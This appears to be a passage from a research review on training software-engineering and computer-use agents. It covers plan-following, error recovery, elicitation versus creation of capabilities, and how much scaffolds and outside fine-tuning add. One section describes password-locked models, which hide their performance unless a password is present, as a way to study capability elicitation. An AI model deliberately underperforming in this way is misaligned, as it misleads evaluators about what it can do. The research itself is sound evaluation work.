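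They also argue that the model learned to plan, since writing a plan helped it more after training. The benefit did grow under the two new scaffolds, but the increases are tiny. It rose from 1.4 to 1.8 points under OpenCode, a gain of two issues, and from 1.8 to 3.2 points under mini-swe-agent, a gain of seven. The benefit fell under Claude Code.

The highest score, 57.2%, came from the trained model writing its own plan in a newer version of Claude Code. Nobody ran the untrained model in that version, so the score doesn't show how much training helped. The new version may have improved every model's results.

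### Following a plan

A plan is only useful if the agent follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied plan-following in 16,991 attempts by SWE-agent, and the paper's latest version covers 21,120. Its results don't clearly show that the quality of plans and adherence to them are the main drivers of success, although Thangarajah and colleagues cite it as evidence for this.

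SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues measured how closely agents followed it with

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity is lower if the agent adds phases of its own. The guesthouse agent found the code, patched it and ran the existing tests, but never wrote a test for the bug. Its coverage and order are both 2/4. Its fidelity is 4/5, because running existing tests counts as an extra phase. The agent fixed the bug efficiently, but its compliance is only 0.58 by this report's calculation, so compliance is a poor measure of how well an agent plans.

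Successful attempts followed the plan slightly more closely than failed ones for Devstral-small (0.92 against 0.90) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.76 against 0.72). The difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3 or for GPT-5 mini, whose successful attempts followed the plan slightly less closely than its failed ones (0.75 against 0.77). GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so it adapted its work to the task.

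The experiments in which Liu and colleagues changed the plan are more informative. Removing the plan lowered all four models' resolve rates, and repeating it every five steps raised them. An incomplete plan was often worse than none, but part of that effect was unrelated to planning, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 cases when the plan left out the reproduction test.

Some habits persisted regardless of the plan. Devstral-small went through roughly the same four phases without one. When a reordered plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, it usually reproduced the bug first anyway. Without a plan, the DeepSeek models tended to go straight from reading to patching. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to training, and recommend fine-tuning models to follow a given plan instead of building in a fixed one. The explanation is plausible, but they compared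 four different models and never tested the same model before and after training.

A scaffold can also enforce a plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the model chose one of four kinds of plan, and a program designed for that kind controlled the execution. This raised success from 48% to 92% in the household game ALFWorld, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with letting the model follow its plan in an ordinary loop. In ALFWorld, at least, many failures came from the model not carrying out its plan.

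Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of training on plans in *Learning When to Plan*. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and write a plan every few moves. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 of these trajectories, and a second copy on the same trajectories with the plans deleted. The copy trained with plans played better. When both copies were then trained with RL, it also improved faster and reached complex goals more consistently.

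Both copies had trained on identical moves, so the format of the actions can't explain the difference. But the planning copy wrote more text before acting, which may help even if the text is not much of a plan. Shen and colleagues found a similarly ambiguous result in software engineering, where the gain from training disappeared when they deleted the teacher's reasoning and kept its tool calls.

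Paglieri and colleagues found better evidence of planning in a further test, where they gave the planning agent plans written by people. After RL, the agent could follow these plans to achieve things it could not manage alone, including collecting diamonds, which completes the game. Human plans did not help in this way after SFT alone. The model seems to have learned to write plans during SFT and to use them during RL.

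*CARL* (2026) also reports that RL improves planning more than SFT does, in this case on puzzles. One suggested reason is that a puzzle can have many valid solutions while the training data shows only one, which the model may memorize. Neither result comes from software engineering, where plans are longer and much harder to check.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Agents also need to change their plans when something goes wrong. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 619 failed attempts by six computer-use agents and looked for the first mistake the agent never corrected. In one attempt, Kimi K3 was supposed to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and wrongly reported at step 43 that it had finished. The median mistake took 17 steps to become obvious, and planning and perception errors made up 57.3% of these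 mistakes.

Hu and colleagues turned these failures into a test in which an agent takes over a failed attempt up to 25 steps after the mistake, without warning, and has to finish the task. They also built 8,577 training trajectories in which an agent takes over a real failure and repairs it. They fine-tuned one copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on these trajectories and another on the same amount of text from successful trajectories in the same set of tasks.

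| Training | Notices the inherited mistake | Solves ordinary tasks (MyPCBench, pass@3) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| successful trajectories | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| recovery trajectories | 35.2% | 24.5% |

In the best-controlled experiment on this question, training on successful trajectories improved the model's ability to notice mistakes by about a quarter as much as training on recoveries did, by this report's calculation. Successful trajectories can still contain some mistakes and repairs, which may explain the small improvement. Most agent training keeps only successful trajectories, so it probably teaches less about recovery than its effect on benchmark scores suggests.

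Noticing a mistake is much easier than repairing it. When the model took over immediately after a mistake, recovery training raised the share of tasks it completed from 1.2% to 4.7%. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it completed none before or after training. The six original agents succeeded in 15.6% of attempts where they recognized the mistake, compared with 12.2% of other attempts.

Skill at ordinary tasks also did not reliably predict how often an agent noticed its own mistakes. Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of MyPCBench from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of its mistakes at any takeover point, while OpenCUA-72B solved only 5.1% but noticed up to 26.1%. This comparison is a little unfair to Kimi K3, because each agent was tested on its own failures and a stronger agent's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

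Recovering from only some errors may not be enough to complete a task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 attempts that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap, since agents can more easily recover from every error on easier tasks.

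Recovery rates can also be misleading. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model practised filling in missing functions before its agent training. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of attempts that hit an error message but still ended in a correct fix rose from 24.8% to 28.8% of all attempts that hit one. But about 90% of all attempts hit an error message, so this figure is close to the overall resolve rate and doesn't show that the model improved at recovery in particular.

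RL can use an agent's own failures more directly. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on command-line tasks. They first used SFT on a stronger model's repairs of the smaller model's failed attempts. During RL, they saved the computer's state after some failures, had the model try several times to recover from each saved state, and compared the results as GRPO does. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%, while standard GRPO reached 28.0%.

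Xie and colleagues also used an AI judge to sort the errors by type, then checked its work by hand. Their model recovered from every type of error more often than the starting model and the GRPO model did. That includes planning errors, such as misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad strategy, though it recovered from no more than 32% of them. Only tool-use errors had a higher recovery rate.

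The gains carried over fairly well to other scaffolds. The model gained 14.6 points under its training scaffold, 12.4 under OpenHands, 10.1 under Terminus-2 and 6.7 under mini-swe-agent. By this report's calculation, the model kept about two thirds of its gain on average under the other three scaffolds, a much larger share than Thangarajah and colleagues found for their planning data. However, these gains came from the whole recipe, including SFT and ordinary RL, and Xie and colleagues did not test the standard GRPO model under the other scaffolds. Recovery training may transfer unusually well, or RL on command-line tasks may transfer this well even without recovery training.

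## Was the ability already in the model before training?

Much of the ability was probably already in the model, at least in software engineering. A model that had been trained to fix bugs without an agent loop needed only 100 agent trajectories to match the best score its base model reached with 5,016. Training also lets agents solve tasks that the starting model failed to solve in ten or even 64 attempts. This may be new ability, or training may have made very rare successes common.

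### What counts as already there

A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in principle the starting model could write almost any trajectory. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore ask which behaviors a model can reach within a limited budget of attempts and search. Some behavior appears in ordinary use, some appears only after many attempts, and some needs a chain of unlikely steps that the model almost never completes. They say training elicits an ability if it makes reachable behavior more frequent, and creates one if it makes reachable a behavior that wasn't before.

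Elicitation alone can produce an enormous jump in scores. Suppose that RL rewards a model for success but also penalizes it for moving away from the starting model. For any two responses a and b, the ideal result of this training is

log (q(a) / q(b)) = log (p(a) / p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b)) / β

where p is the probability of a response before training, q is its probability afterward, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, success earns 1, failure earns 0 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. By this report's calculation, the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 96%, even though the model could already write every one of the successful responses.

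### How many examples it takes

If a model can already use an ability readily, eliciting it should take little training data, because the examples only have to show the model which of its abilities to use. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this on models that researchers had modified to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples, so eliciting an ability can take many examples even when the model already has it.

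Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turned the idea into a measure. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

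Two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 1.0 per example and end at 0.2 after 100 examples. One drops to 0.2 after two examples and has an EDL of 1.6, while the other improves steadily over all 100 and has an EDL of about 40. The second model had to absorb about 25 times as much information from the data to reach the same loss. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning, and reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one.

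*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. A complicated new skill seems unlikely to fit into so few parameters, which suggests that the model already had some of the ability before training.

A model that learned the ability very quickly during training would produce the same results, though. Donoway and colleagues show that one well-chosen example can eliminate all but one of many possible rules. The model may have already known that rule or assembled it on the spot from related knowledge, and the learning curve doesn't show which. They also warn that models pick up an output format early in training, so a steep initial rise in performance may have little to do with the ability itself.

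### Kimi-Dev

The most informative experiment on agents comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in stages and kept four versions:

- the base model
- a mid-trained version, which had also read about 150 billion tokens of material on bugs and code changes
- a cold-started version, which had then learned from another model's written reasoning about bugs
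- an RL version, which had then practised writing fixes and earned a reward when the tests passed

The cold start and RL used Agentless, a fixed workflow in which separate prompts instruct the model to name the faulty file, write a fix or write a test. The model answers each prompt in a single reply and never has to choose the next step.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on between 0 and 5,016 agent trajectories from SWE-smith. The base version scored highest on SWE-bench Verified with all 5,016 trajectories, or about 403 million tokens. The RL version matched that score with 100 trajectories, or about 8.4 million tokens, which is 1/48 as many. With all the trajectories, the RL version resolved 48.6% of the issues.

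They also looked at when the agents got their fixes right. Another model marked the point in each trajectory where the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet rerun its tests. The researchers then graded the code at that point for 1,500 attempts across three runs of the benchmark. The totals in the last column are this report's calculations.

| Version, after 5,016 trajectories | Solved before test feedback | Extra solved afterward | Total |
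|---|---|---|---|
| base | 484 | 94 | 578 (38.5%) |
| RL | 605 | 113 | 718 (47.9%) |

By this report's calculation, the RL version already had 86% of its lead before the agent saw any feedback on its fix. It was also somewhat better at correcting a bad first fix, turning about 13% of its remaining failures into successes, compared with 9% for the base version.

Both versions trained on the same trajectories, so the trajectories alone can't explain the gap. The RL version must have learned to write better fixes in its earlier training, and 100 trajectories were enough for it to use that skill while choosing its own steps. This is good evidence that training on agent trajectories can get a model to use component skills, such as locating and repairing a fault, that it learned in another form.

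But the model may have adapted quickly partly because its earlier training included agent data. About 20 billion of the mid-training tokens were synthetic text with reasoning and agent interactions, and the model was trained on them four times. Counting the repeats, they made up roughly half of the mid-training data by this report's calculation. The mid-trained version also matched the two later versions once it was fine-tuned on 200 trajectories, so the single-reply RL probably contributed less to the fast adaptation than the mid-training did.

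The factor of 48 is also rough. The base version's best score came at the largest amount of data, where learning curves tend to be flat, so a difference of a point or two could change the factor a lot. The base version solved 38.5% of its attempts without any of the special training, so either ordinary pretraining had already given it most of the necessary skills, or the 5,016 trajectories taught them.

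### Near misses in a stronger model

An experiment with a much stronger starting model also suggests that most of the knowledge was in the model before training. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. Its score on the DeepSWE benchmark rose from 31.0% to 43.4%.

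When the starting model failed, it had usually come close to succeeding. When Mehta and colleagues ran it themselves, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put both functions in the specified location and passed every test. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work, since it already had most of the domain knowledge.

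Other improvements are harder to classify. One task required a program for a two-dimensional physics equation, with no correct answers to check against. The starting model wrongly treated the problem as one-dimensional and tested its program under the same assumption. The trained model chose a solution first, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as a check. The training tasks included nothing about such equations, and the technique was probably in the pretraining data. But an agent that uses it can do work that the earlier agent couldn't be trusted with.

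On Terminal-Bench 3, a set of hard command-line tasks, the score rose from 1.4% before training to 12.1% after. Each score comes from a single run, so the results don't show what the starting model could have done with more attempts. If it had a 1.4% chance on every task, it would solve about half of them at least once in 50 attempts, by this report's calculation. But more attempts would not help if it had solved one easy task and had no chance on the rest. Surge AI employs the researchers and built the training tasks.

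### What a stronger teacher can add

Trajectories from a stronger teacher are the most plausible source of new ability, since they can contain solutions the student would never have found. Li and Liu argue that the effect of SFT depends on where the demonstrations come from, so they reject the common view that SFT only elicits abilities and RL creates them.

The sizes of the gains fit this view. In *SWE-Dev*, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on trajectories from DeepSeek-V3 gained about 30 points and reached 36.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Golubev and colleagues gained only nine points from self-training, and self-training lowered the SWE-Gym model's score under OpenHands. If training only unlocked existing skills, a model's own successful trajectories should have worked better. The comparison is loose because the projects used different models, tasks and amounts of data. A teacher also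 supplies solutions to harder tasks.

Scores also keep rising with more data. Ludwig and colleagues' model was still improving at 150,000 pull requests, far more than it should need to learn a format. Donoway and colleagues describe how this can happen when a task depends on many separate pieces of knowledge, since each new example may supply a missing piece until training has covered them all. Software work fits that description, and training on more varied projects does help. But a small mistake can also cause a long task to fail, so slow gains could equally come from a model making fewer mistakes on work it could already do.

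### Does training widen the set of solvable tasks?

Pass@k tests this more directly. If training raises the score on one attempt but the starting model catches up when both get many attempts, training mostly made success more reliable. If the trained model stays ahead however many attempts both get, it can probably solve tasks that the starting model can't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this test on reasoning problems without tools. It concluded that the base models could already produce all of the trained models' lines of reasoning, and could solve some problems that the trained models no longer could.

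Agents might behave differently, because a second search can depend on what the first one found. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model before training, after SFT and after RL. SFT and RL used the same 200 search questions, and the SFT demonstrations came from the dataset's notes on which passages contain the answer. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

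| Questions | Before training | SFT | RL | Gained and lost with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 and 3 |
| two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 1 |
| second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 and 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on the dependent searches, but the evidence is thin. By this report's calculation, a split at least as uneven as five to one would arise by chance about 22% of the time, and three mathematics questions changed in each direction although the training contained no mathematics. If the starting model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it would also fail all 64 attempts more often than not. On a single attempt, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model (33.5% against 36.3%), which is odd for a method that rewards success on each attempt. Their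 own analysis of the searches suggests that RL mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already had.

The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. On the dependent searches, the RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. SFT had made the agent repetitive. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 before training and 46 after RL. Training on demonstrations can therefore narrow what an agent can solve, at least when there are only 200 demonstrations and they all follow one pattern.

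After Golubev and colleagues trained their software engineering agent, it solved more tasks within ten attempts. On newer tasks outside the training set, the share solved within ten attempts (pass@10) also rose, from 40.0% to 52.5% for tasks from May 2025 and from 36.6% to 53.7% for tasks from June. Part of the gain could come from the agent writing fewer bad commands, but ten attempts are too few to show how much.

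The same experiment shows that two models can solve the same share of tasks when given ten attempts but differ greatly in how reliably they succeed on one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, tested for comparison, had the same pass@10 as the final trained model (58.4%) but solved only 22.8% of tasks on one attempt, compared with 39.0% for the trained model.

Two other results suggest that later training mainly adds reliability. *SWE-Master* reports that RL raised the model's score by 3.6 points over its SFT version on a single attempt (61.4% against 57.8%), but by only 0.6 points with eight attempts (70.8% against 70.2%). The eight-attempt score depends on choosing the right attempt, so it isn't quite pass@8. The RL version of Kimi-Dev solved 73.8% of issues within 30 attempts in the single-reply workflow, and 74.0% within ten attempts after it became an agent. Yang and colleagues take this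 as a sign of the agent's greater potential. It also means the agent solved about as many issues as before, in fewer but much longer attempts.

A model may be able to solve a task even if it has failed every attempt so far. When Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, they found a task that their 9-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight attempts. They added one sentence to the issue, stating a requirement that had appeared only in the hidden tests, and the same model solved the task in seven of eight attempts. On the never-solved tasks that passed their audit, the model succeeded in 7.6% of its attempts during RL. That could be new ability, but by this report's calculation, a model that already had a 7.6% success rate on such a task would fail all eight attempts about half the time.

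## How much can outsiders add once developers train agents themselves?

Outsiders can still add a good deal by training a model further, but they usually add little by giving it a different scaffold. On recent models, switching between competent scaffolds typically changes coding scores by only a few points, in either direction. By contrast, the data company Surge AI used RL to raise Kimi K2.7 Code's score on DeepSWE by 12 points, even though the model's developer had already built it for coding. There seems to be no comparable experiment on the strongest closed models, because outsiders don't have their weights.

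### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, the evaluation organization METR compared what OpenAI's training had added to GPT-4 with what METR could add afterward. The comparison used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, cloning a simple web game and looking up answers online. In a basic loop with a command line, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks straight after pretraining, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30%.

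METR then improved the agent around that version. It switched to OpenAI's format for tool calls and added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of single actions. At every step the agent proposed eight actions and carried out the one the reward model rated highest. Together these changes raised the score to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training had added about as much to the score as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

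METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once somebody has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of OpenAI's training, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model. A larger problem is that METR fine-tuned only the model that rated actions, not the model that took them. It also had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered only SFT and probably adjusted a small part of the weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much fine-tuning on trajectories would have added, even in 2024.

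### Measuring gains in training compute

An 8-point gain on one benchmark is hard to compare with a 20-point gain on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts such improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 30%, and similar models trained with three and ten times the compute score 34% and 38%. A scaffold that raises the first model's score to 38% has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

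Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for tools, prompting, scaffolds, fine-tuning and similar techniques. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so it looked like a cheap way for many groups to improve a model.

The measure can be misleading because it depends on how quickly scores rise with compute. On a benchmark where ten times the compute adds only one point, any technique that adds one point counts as a tenfold gain. The measure also doesn't show whether gains from different techniques add up when combined. In preliminary work for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel considered this one of the most important unknowns for anyone judging the risk from open or stolen models, and found the existing data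 insufficient for good forecasts. A 2023 estimate for tool use is a particularly poor guide now, because an outsider can't add much by giving tools to a model whose developer has already trained it to use them.

### What developers now do themselves

Developers have moved many of these improvements into the weights, through mid-training on agent trajectories and training under many scaffolds. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* takes the view that training infrastructure limits coding agents more than model size does. The KAT-Coder team's software rebuilds real projects so that they run and can be tested, turns them into tasks, and rescues trajectories that narrowly failed. The team then ran RL under randomly varied scaffolds. It found that about 16% of the feedback from its sandbox was wrong, and cut that to less than 2%. Finally, it trained five specialist models and distilled them into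 one.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how this kind of training can take over work that scaffolds used to do. Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in agent, and it trains its model in the same scaffold that customers use, on tasks that imitate their sessions. When a long attempt fills the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The reward for the final result also applies to the summaries, so the model learns which details it will need later. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking for a summary with a separate prompt.

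Cursor also applies a penalty for long attempts that rises quickly at first and then flattens. An unnecessary tool call therefore adds a larger penalty on an easy task than on one that needs hundreds of calls. The model sometimes developed unwanted habits, such as doing everything through the terminal or writing its reasoning into code comments, and Cursor added further rewards to stop them.

A model that its developer has trained on agent tasks has already learned most of what the early projects taught with a few hundred trajectories, so an outsider who wants to improve it has to find something the developer missed.

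### Better scaffolds for recent models

METR revisited the question in February 2026 by testing two scaffolds that developers had built for their own models. It usually measures time horizons with ReAct, a simple loop, or Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose actions and rate them. This time it remeasured Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may have been slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was significant.

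Critics had argued that METR's scaffolds made the best agents look weaker than they were, because developers tune Claude Code and Codex to their own models and many programmers credited these tools with much of the progress in 2025. METR responds that neither this comparison nor earlier trials on other Claude and GPT models found a major improvement from using the developers' scaffolds. It suggests that these scaffolds lose some of their advantage because they are designed for use with a person present. For example, GPT-5 often ended its runs under Codex by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply.

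The reply shows that METR did check, but a moderate advantage remains possible because time horizons have wide margins of error. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might work better with Codex, though it doubted that using this version would more than double the time horizon.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated many of the runs unchanged, a control that most scaffold comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model.

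The table compares mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold, with the scaffold made by each model's developer. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) uses 53 tasks from software that serves language models to users. *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives the agent chains of 20 requests, each building on the code it wrote for the previous one. The percentages for the 45 hardest tasks and for the chains are this report's calculations.

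| Benchmark | Model | mini-swe-agent | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 45 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 81% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 391 other tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-Serve | Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-Serve | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| BOBA, 58 chains | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 48% (Codex) |

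The developer's scaffold does better in one row, by two points, and most of its losses are also small. The gap for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Serve is three tasks.

In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues ran three open models under three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Nearly all the rest was unexplained. These percentages understate how much the scaffold and the model can matter. Under the Pi scaffold, Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of the tasks and Inkling 84.1%, but Inkling solved 91.6% under OpenCode. For the two stronger models, the scaffold mainly affected how many tokens they used. Kimi K3 used twice as many per solved task under mini-swe-agent as under Pi.

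### Results that point the other way

Some comparisons show much larger effects. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, including one that translates scientific PDFs. GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on that task under Codex and 42.8 under OpenCode. But each score comes from a single build, and builds vary widely. When another model built the PDF translator three times under one scaffold, its scores had a standard deviation of 14.2. By this report's calculation, the difference between two such builds would have a standard deviation of about 20 points even with the same scaffold. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three builds under identical conditions.

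Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models under several scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68% under SWE-agent but 34% under the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, and that GPT-5 scores 46% and 12%, respectively. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the leaderboard's data and found that, at a given cost, the choice of scaffold explained more of the differences in performance than the choice of model.

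Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on using the general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and that scaffold makes the model take every action by writing Python. A poor fit can greatly reduce an agent's score. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. This is compatible with the small differences in the table above, because every scaffold there works reasonably well with the models. An outsider can gain a great deal by replacing a bad scaffold, but probably not by replacing a good one.

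Even good scaffolds sometimes work poorly with a particular model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower under OpenCode than under the other two scaffolds on Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that reaches the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-swe-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, though that gain still comes from choosing among existing scaffolds.

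The evidence for small effects also comes almost entirely from programming. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing scientific results with code, but 0.15 on the web benchmark Online Mind2Web. The web estimate is very uncertain (range 0.00 to 0.58), but it fits the desktop results, where letting one model run code nearly tripled the number of tasks it completed.

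### What a scaffold test can't tell

Fine-tuning might still add something, because it changes what the model does with the information and tools a scaffold gives it. For example, a model may stop checking its work too early under every scaffold, and training could correct that. The password-locked models described earlier are the extreme case. Without the password, a better scaffold would presumably not help them, but a little training does.

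Steady scores across scaffolds may be a product of training, because developers vary the scaffold during RL so that the model won't depend on a particular one. This robustness doesn't mean that the model has reached its limit.

Cuadron and Gupta ran four models on 58 chains under three scaffolds besides mini-swe-agent. None of the 12 combinations completed more chains than mini-swe-agent, and five completed significantly fewer. GLM-5.3-Flash did worst, completing 15 chains under Codex compared with 32 under mini-swe-agent. Yet this model had plenty of room to improve. On the full set of 280 chains, telling it only that verification had failed and giving it one chance to fix its work raised its completion rate from 51% to 67%.

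The message contains information from hidden tests, so a model working alone would first have to learn to notice its mistakes. The ten models in the study were bad at this. When asked whether finished code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. But they clearly had the ability to fix many of their failures. On average, they completed 51% of chains on a given attempt and 71% at least once in eight attempts, which is the kind of gap RL is good at closing.

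### Training models that are already agents

A direct test requires further training a model that its developer has already trained for agent work, then comparing it with the original under the same conditions. Several experiments in earlier sections come close to this. Surge AI's results with Kimi K2.7 Code are the most relevant because the model is large and recent, although Surge AI has an interest in the outcome.

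Earlier training by the developer seems to leave outsiders much less to add, at least when the new data teach similar work. When fine-tuned on the same trajectories, the coding-specialized version of one Qwen model improved far less than the general-purpose version, and RL on the audited SWE-Gym tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by only a few points.

Outsiders have been able to add more in computer use. CUA-Master-27B came within a point of a later model of the same size by Qwen's developer on OSWorld-Verified, a familiar benchmark, and scored far higher than that model on WeaveBench, an unusual one.

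Cursor is also an outsider, because it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. It continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, and then applied RL. Composer 2 scores 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 61.7% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's scaffold. These scores don't measure how much Cursor added, because that would require testing Kimi K2.5 in the same scaffold. Cursor may also have started from a version of Kimi K2.5 without Moonshot's agent training.

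Two other results from Cursor are more useful. During RL, the model's average score and its best score across several attempts both rose, so the improvement went beyond greater consistency on tasks the model could already solve. Cursor also gave different amounts of extra pretraining to three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which its developer had already specialized for coding. After the same SFT and RL, the copies with lower loss got higher rewards. Extra training by an outsider therefore still helped a specialized model, although Cursor measured this by training reward, not benchmark score.

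Cursor's record of what programmers ask for probably gives it an advantage over most outsiders. The typical task in CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' sessions, changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench sets, and comes with a much shorter request. An outsider is more likely to add something with good data from a neglected kind of work than with another set of GitHub issues.

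### Unfamiliar tasks

Developers' training has also left room for improvement on games with unknown rules. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which the agent must work out the rules by playing. Changing one instruction, so that the agent stopped and reported when it ran into difficulty, raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. When the agent stopped, a short script reminded it of its goal and let it continue, without giving advice about the game. The same change had small and mixed effects on Terminal-Bench, which is closer to the work that developers train for.

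A scaffold written specially for ARC-AGI-3 scored higher still, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov recovered between 34% and 60% of the difference by having a script restart lost games instead of leaving that to the model. The model already had the rule for restarting but did not use it well, which looks like something training could fix. However, the better agents also used more tokens, and the experiment can't separate the effect of better procedure from that of more thinking.

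### When no gain means little

When a model already solves nearly every task in a benchmark, better elicitation can't raise its score much. Claude Opus 5 fails only four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so elicitation could add at most 0.6 points there. Two of the three models in Dan and colleagues' scaffold study were nearly as close to the maximum score. But new scaffolds also added little on the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Serve and the BOBA chains, which all leave more room for improvement. Easy tests are therefore not the main reason that gains from coding scaffolds are small.

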